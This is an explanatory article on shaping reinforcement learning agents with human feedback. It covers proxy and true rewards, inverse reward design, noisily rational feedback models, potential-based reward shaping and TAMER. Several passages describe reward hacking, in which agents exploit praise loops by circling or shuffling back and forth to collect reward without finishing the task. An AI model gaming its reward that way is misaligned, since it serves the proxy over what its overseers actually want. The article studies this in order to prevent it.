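# Shaping reinforcement learning agents with human reward: live feedback, learned rewards and inverse reward design

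## What is a reward function, and how can a person change it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the action. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Over many attempts, the agent tends towards the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. A person who controls the reward function can therefore steer the agent without programming its movements or even knowing how to do the task. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way, and in each case someone had to choose the reward.

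### A floor with six cells

A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot moves around a floor of six cells, in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom left cell, its charging dock is in the bottom right, and a rug covers the cell between them. The robot can reach the dock in two moves by crossing the rug, or in four by going up, along the top row and down again.

Each cell is a state, and each move (up, down, left or right) is an action. The transition function gives the chance of landing in each cell after each move. Every move succeeds on this floor, but a move on a wet floor might fail one time in ten. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the simplest reward scheme for a grid world, which is −1 for every time step and +1 for reaching the goal. Here the move into the dock earns the +1 and every other move earns −1. States,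 actions, transitions, reward and a discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the problem. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards after this shrinking:

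- across the rug: −1 + 0.9 = −0.10
- around the rug: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 = −1.98

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy on this floor crosses the rug. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there by following a given policy. Under the best policy, the starting cell has a value of −0.10. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory guide defines the advantage of an action as the return expected from taking that action and then resuming the policy, minus the value of the state. Moving up from the start therefore has an advantage of −1.98 − (−0.10) = −1.88, while moving right has an advantage of zero because the best policy already chooses it.

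The agent knows none of these figures at first and must estimate them from experience. To do so, it tries actions that have looked poor so far (exploration) as well as repeating those that have worked. The same scheme applies to a language model, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next stretch of text.

### What the reward leaves out

Now suppose the robot's owner hates wheel marks on the rug and would give up five points of reward to avoid a crossing, but nobody included this in the reward function. The function above is then only a proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what the owner wants, and it subtracts a further 5 for entering the rug cell. The robot crosses the rug because it was trained on the proxy. Under the true reward, that trip is worth −5.10 and the detour −1.98, so the owner loses 3.12, which is called the regret of the policy.

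Designers can easily leave such things out because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, they have to foresee every obstacle the agent could meet and set numerical trade-offs between goals. In practice, they therefore write a function, watch how the agent behaves, adjust the function and start again. Even a standard laboratory task needs some balancing. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker whose hand-written reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for effort.

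Some omissions in a reward function go unnoticed until they are hard to fix. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt and writes a reward that favours dirt. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain classifier, which was not trained on lava, produces an arbitrary reading. The reward function turns that reading into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in. Testing on Alice's own lawns could not have exposed the omission, because a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava. A proxy reward can also fail through reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the proxy by means that do badly on the true reward.

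Drafting a reward function more carefully helps only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to employment contracts, which economists don't expect to cover every contingency. They study how to design a good incomplete contract instead. The paper grants that some misaligned rewards come from bad drafting, but better drafting can't fix others, because new information arrives later or engineers have no workable way to reward what they care about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

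"True reward" is a modelling term, and it can mislead. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function might not exist where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste, as with aesthetic judgements. The methods below mostly assume that one exists.

### Four ways for a person to act

The owner who sees the robot heading for the rug could add a number to the environment's reward, which is a form of reward shaping. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, writes this as R̄ = R + H, where R is the environment's reward for a step and H is the person's. The person has to get the amount about right. With an extra penalty of 1 for entering the rug, crossing returns −1.10, which is still better than the detour. With an extra penalty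 of 2, it returns −2.10, which is worse. The penalty has to exceed 1.88, the size of the advantage worked out above, and an owner has no obvious way of knowing that.

Evaluative feedback requires less of the owner, who watches and says "good" or "bad", or presses a button for +1 or −1. An agent can treat this feedback like any other reward, but it may then take the number to mean more than the person intended. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) instead interpret the feedback as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. Under this interpretation, "bad" means that the person would have preferred the expected behavior, without specifying by how much.

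The owner can instead watch a recording of each route and pick the better one, which gives the agent an ordering of the two. Jeon and colleagues use their own rug world to illustrate how much an agent can learn from one comparison. The unknown reward is a set of three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. One answer cuts the space of possible weights in half by removing every reward function on which the rejected route scores higher. But both routes end at the goal, so the agent learns nothing about whether reaching it is good.

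Finally, the person can write or rewrite the function. A written reward function assigns a value, in every state, to everything its designer thought of, which a button press cannot do. It may also assign a value to things the designer never considered, as it did for the lava, but that value is not evidence of what the designer wants. Inverse reward design therefore treats the written function as evidence about the designer's goals, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

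The most useful kind of feedback seems to depend on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ten simulated environments on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions that score whole groups of similar situations. Descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked better in a swimming task, and in some environments agents trained on any of the six kinds did much worse than agents trained on the real reward. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the experiment provides evidence about what each kind can convey, but hardly any about how well people give it.

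### Showing the behaviour instead

In all four cases, the robot acts and the person scores it, ranks it or sets its rules. In a demonstration, the owner instead drives the robot around the rug.

An agent can learn from a demonstration in two ways. It can copy the expert by learning which action goes with which state, which requires no reward function. Or it can use inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding a reward function that would explain the demonstration and then training on that function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this method as starting from a reward function with adjustable parameters and searching for the setting that best accounts for the expert's behaviour. The extra work is useful when the surroundings change, because a reward for avoiding rugs still applies on a floor with a different layout, where a copied sequence of moves is of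 little use.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The owner's detour is consistent with a rug penalty of 2, 5 or 500, and also with a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all routes equally good. Practical methods add further assumptions to choose among the candidates. These methods can work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. A team fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

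Inverse reward design uses many of the same methods as inverse reinforcement learning, and the names are easy to confuse. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from what a person does, while inverse reward design infers it from a reward function that a person wrote.

### The noisily rational person

People press the wrong button, misjudge a recording or drive badly. An agent that took every signal as exact would soon hold contradictory beliefs about its owner. The usual remedy is to assume that the person is noisily rational: likely to pick the signal that serves their objective, but not certain to. In symbols,

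P(signal) ∝ exp(β × value of the signal)

where the sign ∝ means that the agent divides each term by the sum over all the available signals, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The value of a signal is the true reward of the behaviour it stands for. Beta (β), the rationality parameter, sets how reliable the person is. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option.

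Suppose an owner who does not want the rug crossed is choosing between the two recordings. Under the true reward, the detour is worth −1.98 and the crossing is worth −5.10.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(β × value) for the detour | 0.820 | 0.0190 |
| exp(β × value) for the crossing | 0.600 | 0.00004 |
| Chance that the owner picks the detour | 58% | 99.8% |

The agent uses this calculation in reverse, to infer what the owner wants from what the owner chooses. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, that the owner minds the rug (by 5 points) and that the owner does not mind at all. An owner who did not mind would still pick the detour by mistake 45% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 2% of the time at β = 2. So when the agent sees the owner pick the detour, Bayes' rule raises its belief that the owner minds from 50% to 56% if β = 0.1 and to 98% if β = 2. The owner's choice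 is the same in both cases, and nearly all the difference in the agent's conclusion comes from the assumed value of β. That value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

An observation model is an assumption about how likely each signal is, given what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can model very different signals, provided the agent knows which options the person was choosing from. For a comparison, the options are two recordings. For a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have driven, so in their rug world a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does. For a written reward, they are all the functions the designer could have written. Except in comparisons, the agent usually has to guess the set of options, and a wrong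 guess makes its inference unreliable.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and traces its core argument to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959. Rawat and Rust show that economists independently arrived at the same formula for estimating preferences from choices. The rule assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, but Pitis notes that this fails when options resemble each other. For example, if a second, almost identical recording of the detour is added to a choice between one detour and one crossing, the formula raises the chance that the owner picks a detour from 58% to 73% at β = 0.1, though the owner has no new reason to prefer it.

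Using a constant β also treats human error as noise that affects every judgement equally. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that cognitive biases cause systematic errors, more in some contexts than in others. Collecting more answers averages out random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

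### Where the subject sits

Richard Bellman set out Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in 1957. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot, a software agent whose reward function many users built together, among the first human-in-the-loop systems. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and in 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, which learns from live praise and criticism. Inverse reward design followed in 2017, as did Paul Christiano and colleagues' work on learning from comparisons, an approach that developers later applied to language models. In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues treat human-in-the-loop, interactive and collaborative reinforcement learning as names for the same wider field.

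Li prefers the term "collaborative" and sorts the algorithms by how the agent uses what the person provides. Reward-based methods change the number the agent receives, as with the extra penalty for the rug. (Li places TAMER here but mistakenly describes it as taking demonstrations.) Policy-based methods let the person's judgements directly shift the choice of action, value-based methods mix human knowledge into the agent's estimates of future reward, and exploration-based methods steer which actions the agent tries. Li gives inverse reward design a separate heading but omits it from the summary table. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, whose scheme Li builds on, had put an inverse reward design system under the reward function, together with reward shaping and a system that learned from people's answers to queries. Li's separate heading is more useful because inverse reward design, unlike adding to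 a reward, starts from the possibility that the existing numbers are wrong.

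## What happens when human reward is added to the environment's reward?

The extra penalty for the rug is an example of the simplest scheme, in which the agent learns from the sum of the environment's reward R and the person's reward H. For a step in which action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, that is:

new reward = R(s,a,s′) + H(s,a,s′)

Adding human reward to the environment's reward makes two assumptions that someone pressing a "good" button may not have in mind. The first is that the person's numbers are on the same scale as the task reward, so praise of +2 is worth a fifth of a goal with a reward of 10. The second is that the numbers can be meaningfully summed over time, so five rounds of that praise are worth as much as the goal, before discounting.

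### Praise that leads in a circle

Imagine a straight corridor with a goal at the end that pays 10. The agent starts three steps away, no other step pays anything, and the discount factor is 0.95. Walking straight to the goal returns 0.95² × 10 = 9.03. Now a well-meaning person gives +2 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. The direct walk becomes more attractive:

2 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × (2 + 10) = 14.73

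But an agent that steps forward and back for ever collects the praise on every other step:

2 + 0.95² × 2 + 0.95⁴ × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.95²) = 20.51

The agent can do slightly better still by walking to the cell next to the goal and shuffling back and forth there, which returns 21.49 even though the environment's own reward for this is zero.

Weaker praise would have done no harm. Suppose the person gives a reward of h for each forward step. From the cell next to the goal, entering earns 10 + h, while stepping back and forth forever earns 0.95h / (1 − 0.95²), or about 9.74h, so the agent enters only if h is below 1.14. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.21, because later praise then counts for more. To stay under the limit, the person would have to know the discount factor, which is a setting inside the learning algorithm.

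Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

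### A bonus that cancels out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to add reward without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to each step:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. They proved that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is very wrong about which states are good.

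The proof comes from adding up the bonuses along a run. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, they form a telescoping sum: every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the run never ends and discounting shrinks the term to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, which preserves the policies' ranking. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

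In the corridor, let the potential be −2 times the distance to the goal, which gives −6 at the start, then −4, −2 and 0. The three forward steps earn bonuses of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, much like the person's praise. But stepping back from the second cell to the start now brings a penalty of 1.7.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With +2 for progress | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.03 | 14.73 | 15.03 |
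| Forward and back for ever | 0 | 20.51 | 6.00 |
| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

The potential adds 6 to every row, so the direct walk keeps its lead of 9.03. Looping gains the agent no extra reward from the potential. One trip forward and back earns 2.2 − 0.95 × 1.7 = 0.585, and the discounted total over endless trips is 6, the same amount the agent collects by walking to the goal.

A bonus that adds the same amount to every policy's return can still help, because it arrives before the reward at the goal. Without it, the agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, which in the corridor is 9.03, 9.5 and 10. The agent's immediate reward, including the bonus, would then be the advantage of each action. Every correct step would earn exactly 0, and a step back from the second cell would earn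 −0.93. Anyone who knew the state values would not need to train the agent, but Klassen suggests approximating them.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Eric Wiewiora proved that adding the potential to an agent's starting estimates of each action's value leads to the same updates as giving the agent the bonus. A fixed potential therefore acts as an initial guess about those values, which experience gradually overrides.

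### The conditions on the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the limited sense that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the corridor, praise of +1 per forward step leaves the best policy unchanged, as does a penalty of 2 per backward step with no praise, but the designer has to know the corridor to see this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers have found broader families of harmless bonuses, which rely on either extra assumptions or an enlarged description of the state.

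In a finite run, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes only if the last potential is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a nonzero final potential changes the agent's choice. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can enter either of two end states. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shaped rewards are 950 and 109.5, so the agent picks the state with no reward. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the bonus on the final step, but the same problem can then occur one step earlier. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when time runs out, solves the problem. If there is no discounting, Klassen's version of the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state from which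 no more reward can come.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent may still take a long time to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents had to cross a small grid while seeing only nearby cells. In one of the two tasks, a line of lava with a single gap lay in the way. Some agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the same scheme as the praise in the corridor. None of the 20 agents trained with this scheme learned the task.

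In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, made no detectable difference to learning speed compared with no shaping, but it more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Deaths rose because states far from the goal had negative potentials, so under the zero-potential rule, falling into the lava immediately raised the potential to zero. Halfway along the route, falling in earned a bonus of about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to the same total whichever path the agent takes, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that is still moving almost at random has not yet learned that.

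Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. In the task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the narrower field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward an agent collects for standing still under a negative potential (0.3 per step at the start of the corridor above). They raised all the potentials so that standing still was penalized instead, but the loops persisted.

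### Why praise is not a potential

When a person praises progress and ignores retreat, their rewards cannot come from a potential. If the +2 and the 0 in the corridor came from one, the second cell would need a potential of −19.5 for trips between it and the start, but −20.5 for trips between it and the third cell.

People also tend to judge actions, whereas Φ(s) scores states. Researchers have extended potentials to state-action pairs, but Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues show in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that advice can still cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives both pairs a potential of 1. If that action leads from the first state to the second, and the agent takes it again there, the bonus for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting. An expert who doesn't know how the states connect can't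 foresee this.

Most systems that take live feedback have not used the potential-based form. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's table lists eight entries in which human input, such as facial expressions and voice commands, shapes the reward function. Only one used potentials, and in that one people wrote a scoring rule in code. Rewards written by language models have the same weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards carry no guarantee, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs. Giving a bonus once, at a milestone, stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers.

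### Attempts to convert advice into a potential

One obstacle is that people revise their opinions during training, while the 1999 theorem assumed a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) removed that restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* by using the bonus γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The middle terms still cancel, provided the designer uses the same potential for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves.

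They tested this with potentials that carried no useful information. An agent had to learn a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. On every step, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for the state the agent entered. In a second version, the random potentials tended to reward moving away from the exit. The agent learned the 41-step route in both versions, though it took longer than an agent without shaping. This was a clear counterexample to some researchers' belief that an agent's behavior could not settle until its rewards stopped changing. Wiewiora's equivalence does not extend to changing potentials, because the agent's initial value estimates cannot account for later changes.

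In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any advice at all. Call the expert's reward R†. While learning the task, their agent also learns a second value function Φ(s,a), using the negative of the advice, −R†, as its reward. Once learned, a value function equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, on average:

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a). The left side has the form of a potential-based bonus and the right side is the expert's advice, so the guarantee apparently holds whatever advice the expert gives. The team tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that simply added the advice to its reward got worse with practice because it learned that it could go round in circles. The agent with the converted advice learned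 faster than one with no advice.

This result is suspicious because a bonus that equals the raw advice on average should have the same side effects. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error and published it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the term left over after cancelling is −Φ(s,a), which can change which action looks best. The 2015 proof took this term to be the potential's initial value of zero, which is correct only for the first step. After that, the term depends on what the agent has learned so far.

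The 2015 experiments used only good advice, which hides the error in the method. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four cells, with an "expert" that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back in whenever the agent chooses an action. The corrected agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Under steady praise, the learned potential keeps falling, so the value added back is lower than the older values that shaped the rewards. The difference penalizes the actions the expert recommends.

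The proposed replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent still learns a value function from the advice, but uses it only to bias its choice of actions, as some versions of TAMER do. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. With PIES, the agent recovered from the bad advice in the four-cell grid, and good advice sped up learning there, in the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. The speed-up depends partly on tuning, though. In the four-cell grid, the best schedule faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but in practice a user would have to choose a schedule without knowing whether the advice was good.

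A designer can avoid the conversion by asking for judgements of situations. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potential from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The method keeps improving the potential throughout training, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's result, and sets the potential to zero at terminal states.

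### When the environment's reward is wrong

All of these methods treat the environment's reward as correct. Bahrpeyma makes this explicit by having the designer train the agent on the shaped reward but evaluate it on the original one. If the original is only a proxy reward, the theorem guarantees that the person's feedback will not change the best policy under that proxy.

When the robot's reward function leaves out the owner's dislike of wheel marks, potential-based shaping cannot correct the omission. Suppose the owner expresses that dislike as a potential of −5 for the rug cell and 0 everywhere else, with the discount factor of 0.9 used for that floor. Entering the rug adds a reward of 0.9 × −5 = −4.5. Leaving it for the dock adds 5 one step later, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so the robot crosses the rug as before. A plain penalty of 2 did change its route, but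 only because it was not potential-based. PIES would not help the owner either, since her advice would have no weight by the end of training.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list three purposes for human feedback on the reward function: speeding up learning, fitting the agent's behaviour to what the user wants, and teaching it new skills. The guarantee suits the first purpose. To fit the agent's behaviour to her wishes, the owner needs to change which policy is best, so she has to accept the risk of loops and choose the size of her rewards correctly. As Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem does not cover methods that replace the environment's reward with a learned one, unless someone proves a separate link between the two rewards.

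The system's designer therefore has to decide whether to treat a person's feedback as a hint about how to reach the goal or as a correction to the goal. For example, when a robot rolls onto a rug, its owner might press "bad" because they think the rug slows it down or because they want it kept off the rug at any speed, and the button sends −1 in either case.

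## What do people mean when they reward an agent, and how can it learn from that?

The designer of a learning algorithm has to guess what people will mean by their feedback. The earliest systems treated a person's reward like any other reward. Researchers then watched how people train agents, and several of their findings led to new algorithms.

### Reward for things the agent has not done yet

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether the rewards people give are compatible with those that standard algorithms are designed to use. They built a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a player trains a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative rewards. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. At each step, the robot's reward was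 the sum of the player's reward and the environment's.

In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, the same team report that players used rewards to guide what the robot did next as well as to comment on what it had done, and that they changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Suppose the robot has just picked up the flour, and a player sends a reward to encourage it to use the bowl next. Q-learning credits that reward to picking up the flour. If the player does this often, the robot learns to value whatever comes before the step the player wants.

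The players also gave more praise than criticism, as Thomaz (2006) describes in a doctoral thesis on the game. This gives an agent that maximizes its total reward an incentive to prolong the task, because the praise stops when the task is finished.

Thomaz and Breazeal adapted the robot to these habits. They gave players a separate way to direct its attention to an object, so that players no longer had to use reward for guidance. They also made the robot go back to its previous state after a negative signal, in addition to lowering its estimate for the action, as Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues recount in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Even with these changes, the robot still added up the numbers it received.

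### Payment or comment?

A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet may expect the child to learn that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or to infer from the sweet that using the toilet is the right thing to do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues investigated which of these people intend when they teach.

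In their task, a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile grid and has to reach a house in the top right by going up the left side and along the top, without entering the four garden tiles. A teacher who rewards each correct step and mildly punishes the rest creates a reward loop, like the praise in the corridor. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise its rewards could avoid this by rewarding only the final step, or by punishing retreat heavily enough.

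In one experiment, 39 people recruited online watched dogs take single steps, covering all 24 possible moves. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. They then said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of these to nothing at all. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback containing at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. The team repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, and half could use only words. Loops were equally common in both groups, so people seem to use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

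Teachers might still remove the loops as a dog improves. To test this, the team had 37 people train a dog over eight simulated days, with its moves fixed in advance so that it appeared to learn. On the last day, the dog walked a six-step loop through the garden and back, and collected an average net reward of 0.67, on a scale where a treat was worth 1. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier account of this experiment, reports that 24 of the 37 people gave the loop a positive total. Another 41 people then taught a dog that performed perfectly for seven straight days. The average for the loop fell to 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people still praised the correct steps on the way to the house, though less than before, with an average reward of 0.43 each.

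The last three studies, with 180 people each, used learners that actually responded to the feedback. Some tried to maximise their total reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. By the end, people had taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but those teaching reward-maximisers had much less success with the whole task. These learners tended to walk back and forth collecting praise without entering the house. Reward-maximisers could still learn the task, because simulated teachers that praised only arrival and punished wrong turns were able to train every type of learner.

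People did not counter the problem by praising reward-maximisers less. In the first of these studies, they praised the learners that planned ahead slightly more, even though those learners are the best at exploiting a loop. The results were similar when the team replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward as communication. Some people may instead intend it as an incentive but fail to foresee that the agent could repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it. Participants' answers about what dogs prefer count against this, though someone could know that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises without noticing that the dog could arrange to get them. Either way, an agent that maximises this feedback will often learn the wrong behaviour.

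Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) add a theoretical argument in *Social is special*. They imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing them after he graduates, though the mentor no longer reads his work. If praise were simply a reward to maximise, the habit should fade once the praise stopped. Its persistence makes more sense if Allen took the praise as information about good writing.

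### TAMER: predicting the person's judgement

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is older than these experiments but fits their main result. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that a person watching an agent has already considered where its actions lead. An owner who approves of the robot's first step away from the rug is thinking of the whole detour. The approval is then closer to a verdict on the action's long-term worth than to a reward for a single step, and the agent doesn't need to add up future approvals. It only has to predict the next one:

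1. In each state, the agent uses a model to predict how the person would judge each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. When the person presses a button, the program works out which recent actions the press could refer to and divides the credit among them.
3. The program compares the press with the model's prediction for those actions, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.
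4. If the person does nothing, the model stays as it is, since they may have looked away or be satisfied already.

According to a summary of the project by the University of Texas at Austin, the first step uses a discount factor of 0, so the agent ignores later judgements. It also ignores the environment's reward.

Dividing the credit matters when an agent acts faster than a person can react. In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone modeled the person's delay as equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If someone presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

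Most learning agents need to try actions at random from time to time, but TAMER agents often don't. If the person keeps criticising an action, the agent eventually predicts a worse judgement for it than for some alternative, and tries the alternative.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, where each action was the final placement of a piece. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One earlier learning program had cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods did far better in the long run, and the best cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER agents beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts, and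 then the two were about equal.

TAMER avoids loops as long as the person rates a step back lower than a step forward, because the agent then never chooses to step back. The 16 people who praised any step onto the path would cause it more trouble, because if both steps earn the same praise, the agent predicts equal judgements for them and has no reason to head for the house.

### Learning from the screen

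The original TAMER used a linear model of the person's judgement and a short list of features describing the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced this model with a neural network that works from the pixels on a screen, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. In that game, the player positions a character, releases a ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

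Two frames of the game contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. The team therefore first trained part of the network, without human help, to compress the frames into 100 numbers, so only the rest had to learn from people. People gave feedback only about once every 25 steps of the game, so the program stored each piece and reused it many times.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and passed a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers. Agents trained by another nine people, using the original TAMER on the same images, learned nothing useful. People can evidently recognise a good throw without being able to make one, which gives feedback an advantage over demonstration here.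 However, each trainer's score came from playing only twice, and the team tested no other game.

The experiment also showed a weakness in the assumption about delays. Many trainers waited to see how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, before giving feedback. When the program assumed delays of around half a second, it gave the throw too little credit, and the agents learned worse than when it spread the credit evenly over about four seconds.

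### COACH: judging against what the agent usually does

TAMER works best if people judge the same action the same way throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

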